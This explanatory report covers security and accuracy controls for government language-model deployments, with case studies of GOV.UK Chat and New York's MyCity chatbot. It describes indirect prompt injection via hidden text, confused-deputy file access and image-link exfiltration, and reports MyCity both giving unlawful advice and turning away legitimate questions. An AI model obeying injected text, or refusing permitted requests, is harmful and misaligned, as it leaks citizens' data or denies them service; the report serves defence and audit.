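# Control objectives for deploying language models in public institutions: grounding, access control, approval gates and prompt-injection defence

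## The five requirements and how a language model works in a public office

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Public bodies use these models to answer citizens' questions, search internal guidance, summarise case files and draft letters. NASCIO, the association of US state chief information officers, surveyed 51 state and territorial officers in 2025. Of these, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. These figures measure the share of governments where staff use the tools, not how many staff use them or for what.

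Before a public body deploys such a system, it can require the system to meet certain conditions. Auditors call these conditions control objectives.

### Objectives, controls and tests

The term "control objective" comes from computer auditing. In 1996 ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, published the COBIT framework, whose name originally stood for Control Objectives for Information and Related Technology. A control objective states what must be true of a system for its risk to be acceptable, but not how to achieve it. A control is a specific technical or organisational measure that serves the objective and can be tested.

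Suppose the objective is that staff see only the case files their jobs require. One control would be for the search tool to check a staff member's role before returning any file. To test it, an auditor logs in as a clerk from the parking-permits team, asks for a tenant's benefit file, and checks that the tool refuses the request and logs it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls for federal systems and a guide to assessing them. According to NIST, an assessment should establish whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. A role check can meet the first two criteria and fail the third if the office has given the "benefits" role to 400 people who never handle a claim. NIST also divides controls into smaller "determination statements", which assessors check one at a time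 so that they don't pass a control on a general impression.

Language models make testing harder. A role check gives the same answer every time, so one wrong answer is a bug, but a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. A single good answer proves little, so the tester has to run many attempts and report how often the model answers correctly. This is a large part of why engineers prefer to put controls in the ordinary software around the model where they can.

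### The five objectives

For a public body's language model, five objectives cover most of the ground:

1. Answers rest on official, current sources, and a reader can check them. The usual name for this is source grounding.
2. Staff, members of the public and the model itself reach only the data that their role or task requires, and an audit trail records every use. An audit trail is a time-ordered, tamper-evident record from which someone can later reconstruct who did what, with which data and on whose authority.
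3. A person with the proper authority decides whenever somebody's rights or entitlements are at stake.
4. Hostile text cannot take control of the system, and other software checks what the model produces before displaying it or acting on it.
5. Usage, and with it spending, stays under a cap.

A bank would want most of these too, but a tenant who is unhappy with the housing benefit office cannot take the claim elsewhere, as a bank's customer could. The office's decisions also need a basis in law and reasons that the tenant can challenge, and a model's suggestion is not such a reason. Records matter more in a public office as well. Shakudo, an AI software vendor, reminds its US government customers that the Freedom of Information Act can cover records an agency creates with a supplier's help, so the agency must be able to retrieve them and explain what happened to them. Shakudo also notes that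 Congress sets most federal IT funding year by year. An agency that overspends on AI partway through the year may therefore have to ask a legislature for help, whereas a company could move money between budgets.

Meeting all five requirements would still leave some risk. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023; revised January 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, advises authorities to do their own risk analysis before using generative AI in their work. It warns that risks may remain even after an authority has taken every countermeasure in the guide, partly because some come from the nature of the models. A named person then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

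### One letter through the system

A hypothetical housing-benefit office uses a language-model assistant that reads claimants' letters, retrieves the benefit rules and the claimant's case file, drafts replies, and can update records. A tenant whose employer has cut her hours from 30 a week to 16 writes to ask whether her benefit will go up. A scanner turns her letter into text.

The office has already written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its software places ahead of every request. These instructions require the model to answer only from the rules supplied, write plainly and never promise a payment. The software joins the system prompt and the letter into one text and sends it to the model. The model processes this text as tokens, units that are often only part of a word. As Alt and colleagues explain, it then uses probabilities learned in training to predict what is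 likely to come next.

The office's instructions and the tenant's letter reach the model in that same stream, which is where the objective on hostile text first applies. Somebody could hide a line in a letter, for example as white text on a white page in an uploaded PDF, instructing the model to treat the claimant as eligible for the full rate. This is prompt injection, the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text sits in a document, email or web page that the model processes. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2023), a non-profit whose lists of common software flaws are widely used by security teams, gives the example of a job applicant who hides such a line in a résumé so that the model's summary for a recruiter describes the candidate as excellent. A claimant's letter carries the same risk because its writer is an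 outsider with an interest in the result, and the caseworker may never see the hidden line. OWASP attributes the weakness to the models' failure to separate instructions from data, for which no complete fix exists inside the model.

The security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's 2026 guidance to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the model's hidden context, which includes the system prompt. The housing office should therefore keep passwords out of the system prompt, and probably also the thresholds that trigger a fraud check.

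The next step is retrieval. The model's training did not include this tenant's file and may have included last year's rates, so the office uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a document store and gives them to the model to answer from. In a common design, the software has already split the rules into short passages and converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. It then converts the question into an embedding, picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to it, and adds them to the text it sends to the model.

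A grounded answer is one that the retrieved sources support, so grounding depends on retrieval. A grounded answer can still be wrong. If the store still holds a superseded rate table, the model may accurately quote outdated rates. If the search finds the rule on reduced hours but misses the one on reporting the change late, the draft can be consistent with every retrieved passage and still mislead the tenant.

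For access control, the search for the case file should run with the permissions of the caseworker who opened the letter. Many systems instead give the assistant its own account, and designers may be tempted to let that account open every file in the building. A hidden instruction in one tenant's letter could then make the assistant fetch her neighbour's file. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into using them.

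The model now writes a draft, one token after another, which will be equally fluent whether or not the rules support it. It also produces a tool call, a request for other software to do something. Here the request specifies a function for updating records, the case number and the new figure of 16 hours. The model cannot access the database directly. Ordinary software receives the request and either carries it out or refuses, which makes this a good place for a control. An agent is a system that works through a task in several such steps, using the result of each in the next.

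Recording the new hours will change what the tenant receives, so the software should hold the request until a caseworker has decided. This hold is called an approval gate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates access control, which governs the data a system may reach, from "action control", which governs what it may infer and do. It also keeps recommendation, decision and execution apart. In the housing office, the model may recommend the change and the database may execute it, but the caseworker decides. Choosing which changes need a gate takes some thought, because one that looks harmless, such as a new phone number, could well be the first step in diverting a payment.

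Finally, the draft appears in the caseworker's browser. A hidden instruction may have made the model include a link to an image on an outside server, with the tenant's details written into the image's address. If the browser loads the image automatically, it sends those details to the attacker without anyone clicking. This flaw is called insecure output handling, which means passing model output to a browser, database or other software without checking it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* uses a newer name for the flaw and likens it to giving users indirect access to extra functions, since whoever controls the prompt can shape the output.

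The audit trail has to record who opened the letter, which passages and files the search returned, what change the model requested, and who approved it. The cost limit also has to cover the whole process. Suppliers often charge for each token of input and output, as EY's *Scaling AI in government* explains, while an agency that hosts its own model pays for the computers. If the system prompt takes 1,000 tokens, the letter 400, the retrieved rules 2,000 and the case file 3,000, the input comes to 6,400 tokens, and the software commonly sends all of it again at each step. Five steps then use 32,000 input tokens for a letter of perhaps 300 words. The number of steps is also hard to predict. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, another security company, that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, with failed steps repeating. Cohen recommends budgets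 per user and per session, limits on steps and tool calls, and an automatic cut-off, because a limit on chat messages would miss most of these operations.

### The OWASP Top 10

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications introduced much of this vocabulary or made it standard. For the 2023 edition, nearly 500 experts described 43 possible threats and chose ten by vote. OWASP announced the 2025 edition in November 2024 (OWASP, 2024) and published the current one on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The table uses the 2026 order and names.

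| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: nearest entry, overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
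| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling (2023: insecure output handling) | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Insecure plugin design and model theft, seventh and tenth in 2023, no longer have entries of their own.

Excessive agency covers damage that a system does because its builders gave it too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act on its own. The housing assistant would have excessive agency if its update function could also delete records, if its account could write to any claimant's file, or if it changed entitlements without a caseworker. The entry rose three places as organisations moved from chat windows to agents. Unbounded consumption rose four, although Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest. In 2023 the unbounded consumption entry was mainly about attackers overloading a service. OWASP widened it in the 2025 edition to include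 unexpected costs, and the 2026 edition stresses how little effort an attacker now needs to trigger heavy computation.

OWASP widened its entry on improper output handling in 2026 to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output, even though the entry fell from fifth to last. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, attributed the fall to the entries above it becoming more urgent. An office could easily take the lower rank to mean that the risk has shrunk, but the housing office still needs to strip that image link.

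The 2026 ranking is the first to use data on real incidents. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders wanted one noisy year of data to be able to move an entry but not to overturn the experts' judgement.

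Hundreds of people contributed to the document, but Rock Lambros, who worked on the comparison, writes in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) that the expert judgement came from a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. Agreement between the expert and incident rankings was 0.20 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The two rankings may therefore agree moderately or no better than chance, so the exact order of the ten deserves little weight.

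Prompt injection, for instance, came first in the vote and twelfth by incidents. In the 2026 document, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP argues that teams fight injection so hard that few clean attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but counts would also be low if attacks were rare or went unnoticed. Lambros offers a more convincing explanation. Vulnerability databases record flaws in specific versions of products, but when a model follows instructions in untrusted text, the failure has no version number and no patch. Monitoring software doesn't register a fault either, because the answer is still fluent and confident. An office that has logged no injections therefore has little evidence that none occurred.

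By contrast, practitioners rank misinformation near the bottom of the list, although it ranks near the top based on incidents. This gap, which Invicti calls the widest on the list, suggests that grounding deserves more attention than security teams tend to give it.

Lambros would spend first on risks where expert opinion matches the incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports close agreement on sensitive information disclosure, and in OWASP's September announcement Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity names excessive agency as the clearest case. To address these two risks, the housing office would start with file permissions and limits on the update function. These controls also fit the main advice of the 2026 edition, which is to assume somebody will eventually fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when they do.

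Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that security teams will respond by adding approval steps, and that these cannot work well because an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would prefer systems that detect their own failures quickly and adapt. His objection has some force for an agent with free access to a software company's servers, but much less in the housing office, where the caseworker only has to approve one change to one record, with the tenant's letter open beside it.

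## Source grounding: GOV.UK Chat and New York City's business chatbot

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers the public's questions about British government services, such as tax, childcare and visas. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind the GOV.UK website, built it, and it has been available to anyone with the GOV.UK phone app since spring 2026. New York City opened a similar tool for business owners in 2023 and took it down in early 2026. Officials in both places promised answers drawn from government pages, so the two cases show what source grounding requires in practice and how a public body can fall short of it.

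GDS started with a prototype in July 2023. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes its first live trial, in which 1,000 invited users put questions to a system that searched GOV.UK and passed whole pages to an OpenAI model. The system couldn't answer some questions because the pages were too long for the model. In a few cases the model made things up, mostly when the question was ambiguous or inappropriate. GDS concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK and kept the tool in trials for another two years.

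### From the question to the answer

Suppose a landlord asks, "Do I pay tax on the rent from my flat?" Much of the work has happened before she types anything.

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. Software filters these to about 100,000 using each page's metadata (labels such as its document type), according to *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's (GDS) official transparency record for a 2025 test in the app. The filter removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, and GDS also uses metadata to favour authoritative and current pages. Filtering also limits what the chatbot can answer. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the tool draws on general guidance and leaves out the manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, where many of the harder answers are.

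The software then splits each page by heading, which produces about 700,000 passages, roughly seven to a page. Each passage keeps the headings above it because, without them, a sentence like "the first £1,000 is tax-free" could be about savings interest, casual trading or rent. Whenever an editor publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the search index, which solves much of the problem of outdated rules.

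When the landlord sends her question, a pattern-matching program checks for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. A guardrail (an automatic safety check) blocks inappropriate requests. A language model then classifies the question and picks a response from a fixed set of strategies, a step GDS calls question routing. A greeting gets a greeting, a request for advice gets a refusal with some suggestion of where to go next, and a genuine question goes on to the search. GDS later enabled the system to ask her to clarify an ambiguous question.

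The semantic search compares embeddings, so it can connect "the rent from my flat" with a page about letting property. But an old press release about landlords may match just as well as the current guidance. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a re-ranking step that deals with this. GDS staff reviewed every type of document on the site and gave each a weight, which the software uses to move current and relevant guidance up the results. GDS says some edge cases remain and it is still working on retrieval.

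The model receives the best passages as structured data, with the page's description and headings attached to each one. It is instructed to answer only from this material and to cite what it uses. GDS credits this with stopping the model from inventing web addresses. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer and points to the nearest guidance.

Before the landlord sees the draft, a second guardrail runs it through a language model again to check for advice, tone and quality. Ruby Flanagan triggered this check while testing the tool for Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*, when she asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. After two refusals, her third attempt returned a message that the response did not meet the chatbot's content guidelines. The check worked as intended there, but spotting advice is a different task from comparing every fact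 with its source, so a false statement in a neutral tone could well get through.

### Grounded, accurate and complete

GDS measures the system against six criteria, and expects each new version to improve on at least one without getting worse on the others:

1. **Groundedness**: the response strictly follows the GOV.UK content that the search retrieved.
2. **Relevance and answer rate**: the response addresses the question, and the system correctly handles questions outside its scope.
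3. **Factual accuracy**: every fact in the response agrees with GOV.UK.
4. **Factual completeness**: the response includes all the necessary details.
5. **Reliability**: performance and answers are consistent.
6. **Reputational safety**: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate output.

Groundedness, accuracy and completeness are easy to confuse because a good answer has all three. An assessor checks groundedness by comparing the answer with the few passages that the search returned, accuracy by comparing it with GOV.UK as a whole, and completeness by comparing it with everything the user needed to know.

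The consumer group Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income. The chatbot correctly answered that landlords pay income tax on rent and that the first £1,000 is tax-free, but it left out that a landlord must choose between this allowance and deducting actual expenses. Suppose a landlord collects £6,000 in rent and has £3,500 of allowable expenses. She should deduct the expenses and pay tax on £2,500. If she reads the answer and deducts both, she declares £1,500 and underpays.

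An answer can also be grounded but false, like the housing office's outdated rates, and this can happen even when every page is current. A parent might ask about Tax-Free Childcare, a government top-up for working parents, and the search might return a passage about the 15 free hours a week that three- and four-year-olds in England get whatever their parents earn. "There is no upper income limit" follows from that passage but is wrong about the top-up. If the model instead adds a correct fact from its training, the answer is accurate but not grounded, and a user who follows the links will find nothing to confirm that fact.

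The criteria also conflict. GDS could raise accuracy by having the system refuse every difficult question, but the answer rate would fall.

### What the pilots measured

GDS reported on two large pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 question-answer pairs | answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
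| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers and count one as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says the inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question, so the figure does not mean that one answer in ten is false. GDS does not say how many were false and how many were incomplete.

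GDS reports separately that the chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions. GDS does not say which questions the 90% refers to, but the figure more likely covers only answered questions, because 90% of in-scope questions can't get an accurate answer if only 88% get any answer. On that reading, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79), 9% get an inaccurate one and 12% get none.

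User ratings barely changed even though accuracy scores improved. In the app survey, 73% found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, compared with nearly 70% and just under 65% in the first trial, which used a much weaker model. The app survey had only 45 responses, so the true share who found it useful could plausibly be from about 59% to 84%, and the two groups of users may have differed.

One likely complaint is that GOV.UK Chat is slow. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers. GDS could shorten the wait by showing the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, as most commercial chatbots do, but it would first have to redesign some of its safety checks because the second guardrail checks the answer before the user sees it.

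GDS also counted 508 attempts at jailbreaking (tricking the system into an inappropriate or harmful response) and says its guardrails stopped them all. This result is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^508, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.59%.

That calculation assumes that future attempts resemble the ones in the pilots and that GDS noticed every success. The first assumption is weak, because attackers learn from failure and can keep trying. An attacker with a 0.59% chance of success per attempt would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. GDS reports in its transparency record that the UK's AI Security Institute found the system resilient overall but could not guarantee that no jailbreak would ever work. A successful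 jailbreak would do limited damage, because the chatbot reads public guidance and has no access to anyone's tax or benefit records.

### Tests by outsiders

The app officially launched in mid-May 2026, and tax specialists started testing it immediately. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns for taxpayers who can't afford professional advice, published its results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). LITRG was happy with the answer to one question, which asked whether £5,000 of bank interest required a tax return. The chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold and mentioned that other factors could still require a return.

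The group then asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, and the chatbot answered that it would not. In fact, the tax system generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver can owe tax on a gain without receiving any money.

LITRG asked whether somebody with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay the winter fuel payment, a heating subsidy for pensioners. The chatbot began with a confident "No". But repayment depends on total taxable income, and the threshold is £35,000, so a little over £2,000 from savings or a part-time job would change the answer. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but LITRG reasonably worries that people will stop reading after the first line.

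Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, asked GOV.UK Chat whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect Tax-Free Childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the chatbot answered that eligibility would continue because the scheme has no upper income limit. In fact, parents lose the benefit when their adjusted income goes over £100,000. The conclusion may have been right, because a rise to exactly £100,000 stays within the limit, but the reason was false. A parent who believed it might accept another £500 and lose the entire top-up. Neidle also asked about selling two MacBooks on eBay for £1,300, and the chatbot brought up capital gains tax, which does not apply to them.

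These tests don't refute the 90% figure. LITRG says its results suggested lower accuracy for tax, but that its sample was much smaller and covered no other subject. Specialists also choose questions they expect to be difficult. The tests show that most of these errors occur where the rule depends on a fact the user didn't mention or on an exception the answer left out. GDS's clarifying questions are for ambiguous wording, but the winter fuel question was clear, and the system would have had to notice that a fact was missing.

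*Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), GDS's launch post for the tool, lists tax first among the subjects in greatest demand, followed by driving and transport, and benefits. An average over all topics could hide a weak result on tax, the topic people ask about most.

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, defended the tool to The Times, saying it had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was much more accurate than "the human context". That may be true, since call-centre staff make mistakes too, but Murray's quoted remarks include no error rate for them. The government also stresses that the chatbot gives information, not advice. Neidle replied that it gives the impression of advising. The distinction is hard to maintain when people type in their own salary and read that they will still be eligible.

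GDS wrote on 14 May that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions since a quiet release on 26 March, with "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. At the pilot's error rate, that would mean around 1,300 inaccurate or incomplete answers in seven weeks if all of those questions were in scope. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), which GDS published in August, covers the app's warnings and layout but contains no accuracy figures.

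### Models without the official pages

People also put these questions to ordinary chatbots, so a fair test of GOV.UK Chat has to include a comparison with them. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built a set of test questions at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, with partners in the US. They had a language model use 2,781 GOV.UK pages to write 22,066 questions in the style of real people, each with an expected answer based on the page. They tested 11 general-purpose models, seven of them on 7,355 questions and the four ChatGPT models on 500.

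To score a reply, the software breaks it into single claims and asks another model which of them the expected answer supports. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that have support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

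If the expected answer has 8 facts and a model makes 16 claims, 8 of them supported, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the score is 0.67. A long reply therefore loses marks for claims that go beyond the official answer, even if they are true.

Without examples to imitate, the models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87. Medians were higher, from 0.86 to 0.96, so most replies were good and a minority were very bad. A summary from the Open Data Institute includes examples of the bad replies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, generated the claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Qwen3-32B generated advice that a pregnant woman could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

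The absolute scores may be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.87, the highest of all, even though its replies contained on average about 17 more claims than the expected answers. If the expected answer has ten facts, roughly 21 of Haiku's 27 claims must have counted as supported by those ten. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, may have accepted claims too readily. According to the institute's summary, models also became less accurate when researchers gave them examples to follow, but this is hardly a general rule, since average scores in the full results fell for six models and rose for five.

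The refusal rates are more informative. Without examples, no model declined more than 1.4% of the questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. Some of those are failures in which the search missed existing guidance. But a system that must answer from retrieved passages can treat an empty search as a signal to stop, which a model working from memory can't do.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff manually assessed the replies to 22 of the questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, but recurring faults included presenting old rules as current and giving one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

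GOV.UK Chat's constantly updated index should do a lot to prevent answers based on old rules. It will help less with differences between the four nations, since a current, official passage about England can be irrelevant to someone in Glasgow. GDS says its tool scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, which is plausible, but it gives no scores for the others. The outside testers looked either at GOV.UK Chat or at general models, so none of them compared the two on the same questions.

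### New York's chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams announced the MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, in October 2023. The city promised business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024 the non-profit newsroom The Markup tested the chatbot and published *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The chatbot said that employers could take their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

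The city left the chatbot online. Adams said his staff would fix the problems, and his chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, the online map service. The city added a more prominent warning to the website, telling people not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes (*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). The city had apparently not made the new warning available to the model.

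GDS had already published a similar finding about its own prototype in January 2024, reporting that it was sometimes wrong and not yet good enough. GDS learned this from 1,000 invited users, whereas New York found out from journalists five months after opening its tool to everyone.

The chatbot improved, although it is hard to say by how much. The city's technology office claimed an accuracy of over 95%. In December 2025 the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*, which found that the office had divided by the number of prompts in one of its records instead of the number of questions people had asked. Dividing by questions asked gave an accuracy that ranged from 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "room for improvement".

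That range includes GOV.UK Chat's 90%, but headline figures from different systems are not directly comparable when the scoring rules differ. GDS counts an answer as a failure if it misses part of the question, while New York excluded its weaker answers. GDS also publishes its answer rate, so readers can combine it with the 90% figure.

The auditors and the technology office had a similar dispute over user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction. The technology office preferred a figure of about 2.25%, roughly the result of dividing 50 by the total number of questions, which treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Neither figure is a good estimate for users in general, because people who leave ratings differ from those who don't.

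The auditors' own tests are better evidence, and they concern what GDS calls reliability. When asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it only knew about New York City government topics, but it gave a detailed answer when asked again in the same words. It failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and succeeded when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording would be hardest on people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. So by 2025 the chatbot had the opposite fault to the one in 2024, because it was turning away questions it should have answered, including 23 of the 48 such questions in one of the city's own reviews.

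In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called New York City's business chatbot, which cost around half a million dollars, "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the beta test had ended, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In July City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed that the chatbot was gone and reported no sign yet of a new city office for checking algorithmic tools, which was due by June under a 2025 law.

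The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation has meanwhile updated its rules for staff. Its *NYC Use Guidance* tells them to test a system rigorously in small internal trials before wider use, and to check that a cited document contains what the model attributes to it. The guidance gives releasing a chatbot without first consulting prospective users as an example of poor practice.

### What a disclaimer achieves

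Both chatbots carried warnings. Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* recorded that a city spokesperson pointed to MyCity's warnings when journalists asked about its errors in 2024. GOV.UK Chat shows new users a screen explaining that AI can make mistakes, and its answers include source links and a reminder to check them.

These warnings may do little to change what people do. In the first GOV.UK trial, some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, says that users of automated systems in general also overlook signs of error or assume that the machine's judgement is better than their own. The most direct evidence would be the share of users who open the linked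 pages. GDS analysed 4,764 user journeys in its web pilot, but its summary doesn't include that share.

The warning also conflicts with the tool's purpose. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* promised "clear, reliable answers instantly" in place of a phone call or a search through 80,000 pages. People save that time only if they rely on the answer. If everyone checked the guidance as instructed, the chatbot would mostly be a better search engine, which would still be useful but is not what the department advertised.

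The other effect of a disclaimer is legal, and here it may work rather well, at least for the government.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided in 2024, the airline's chatbot told a customer to buy an ordinary ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required a request before travel. A Canadian small-claims tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. The airline was liable even though the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, because the customer had no reason to trust one page over the other. The article adds that a general disclaimer counts for less when a company invites important questions and answers them without qualification.

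Kevin Kim, then New York's commissioner for small business services, mentioned the Air Canada case at a public panel in March 2024 and said, "That can't happen to government." He was talking about losing people's trust, but the remark is also close to true as a description of American law.

Under the doctrine of estoppel, a person who relies on someone's statement can sometimes prevent them from going back on it. US courts rarely allow this against the government. In Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill (1947), a government agent had told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat was insurable. Published regulations excluded it, the crop failed, and the Supreme Court held that the regulations applied even though the farmers had never seen them. Unlike in the Air Canada decision, the correct text published elsewhere was enough to defeat the claim.

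Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990) is even closer to the case of a chatbot working from an outdated page. A retired Navy welder with a disability pension asked how much he could earn without losing it, and a Navy employee gave him an out-of-date form. He relied on it and lost six months of benefits. The Supreme Court refused to restore them because, under the Constitution, only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. The court has never ruled out estoppel against the government entirely, but lower courts usually require deliberate misconduct.

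New York's courts are about as strict with claims against the city. In Parkview Associates v. City of New York (1988), the city had mistakenly issued a permit for a tower that broke its zoning rules, and the state's highest court let the city revoke the permit after construction had begun. The developer eventually had to remove the top 12 of 31 floors. A restaurant that kept its workers' tips, relying on an answer from MyCity, would probably have fared no better. Its owner might have had a defence against criminal charges, since courts sometimes hold it unfair to prosecute people for following official advice. The workers could still have sued for their tips.

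British law gives more protection to people who rely on wrong official advice. According to Which?, a taxpayer who acts on wrong information still owes the tax, but HMRC may have to stand by its incorrect advice if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. HMRC looks at whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would end up worse off. The first requirement goes back to a 1990 case brought by MFK Underwriting, in which the High Court said that a taxpayer can rely only on a statement that is clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualification.

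The warnings matter here because they make an answer conditional on the user checking it. Which? considers it unlikely that a chatbot error would overturn a fine or penalty. LITRG likewise tells its readers that responsibility stays with the taxpayer, and suggests that they take screenshots.

The advice to take screenshots is good, because users can see their own conversations for 90 days and GDS keeps its copy for 12 months. Someone who asked in May 2026 about income for the 2026–27 tax year would not have to file a return until January 2028, by which time both records would be gone.

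So in both countries most of the loss falls on the person who believed the answer, who is also least able to tell that it was wrong. A public body has little financial reason to prevent such errors unless it creates one. For example, it could promise not to charge penalties when its own logs show that the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and keep those logs long enough for people to use them.

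## Access control and audit trails: assistants for government staff

In February 2026 Massachusetts began giving ChatGPT to its state employees, who handle tax returns, medical histories and benefit claims. The main danger with a public chatbot such as GOV.UK Chat is a wrong answer, because it retrieves only public information, but a staff assistant also does harm if it gives a correct answer to someone who has no right to it.

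### The Massachusetts assistant

Governor Maura Healey announced the tool on 13 February for the whole executive branch, nearly 40,000 people, according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association. The three-year contract with OpenAI costs roughly $4.3 million a year, as the news outlet CommonWealth Beacon reports, or about $108 per employee. The state suggests using the assistant for drafting, outlining, summarising and quick research, but doesn't require anyone to use it. Healey presented Massachusetts as the first state to do this, but Pioneer Institute's *Massachusetts State Government and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disputes that because Vermont, New Jersey, Maryland and Utah had already built or bought similar tools.

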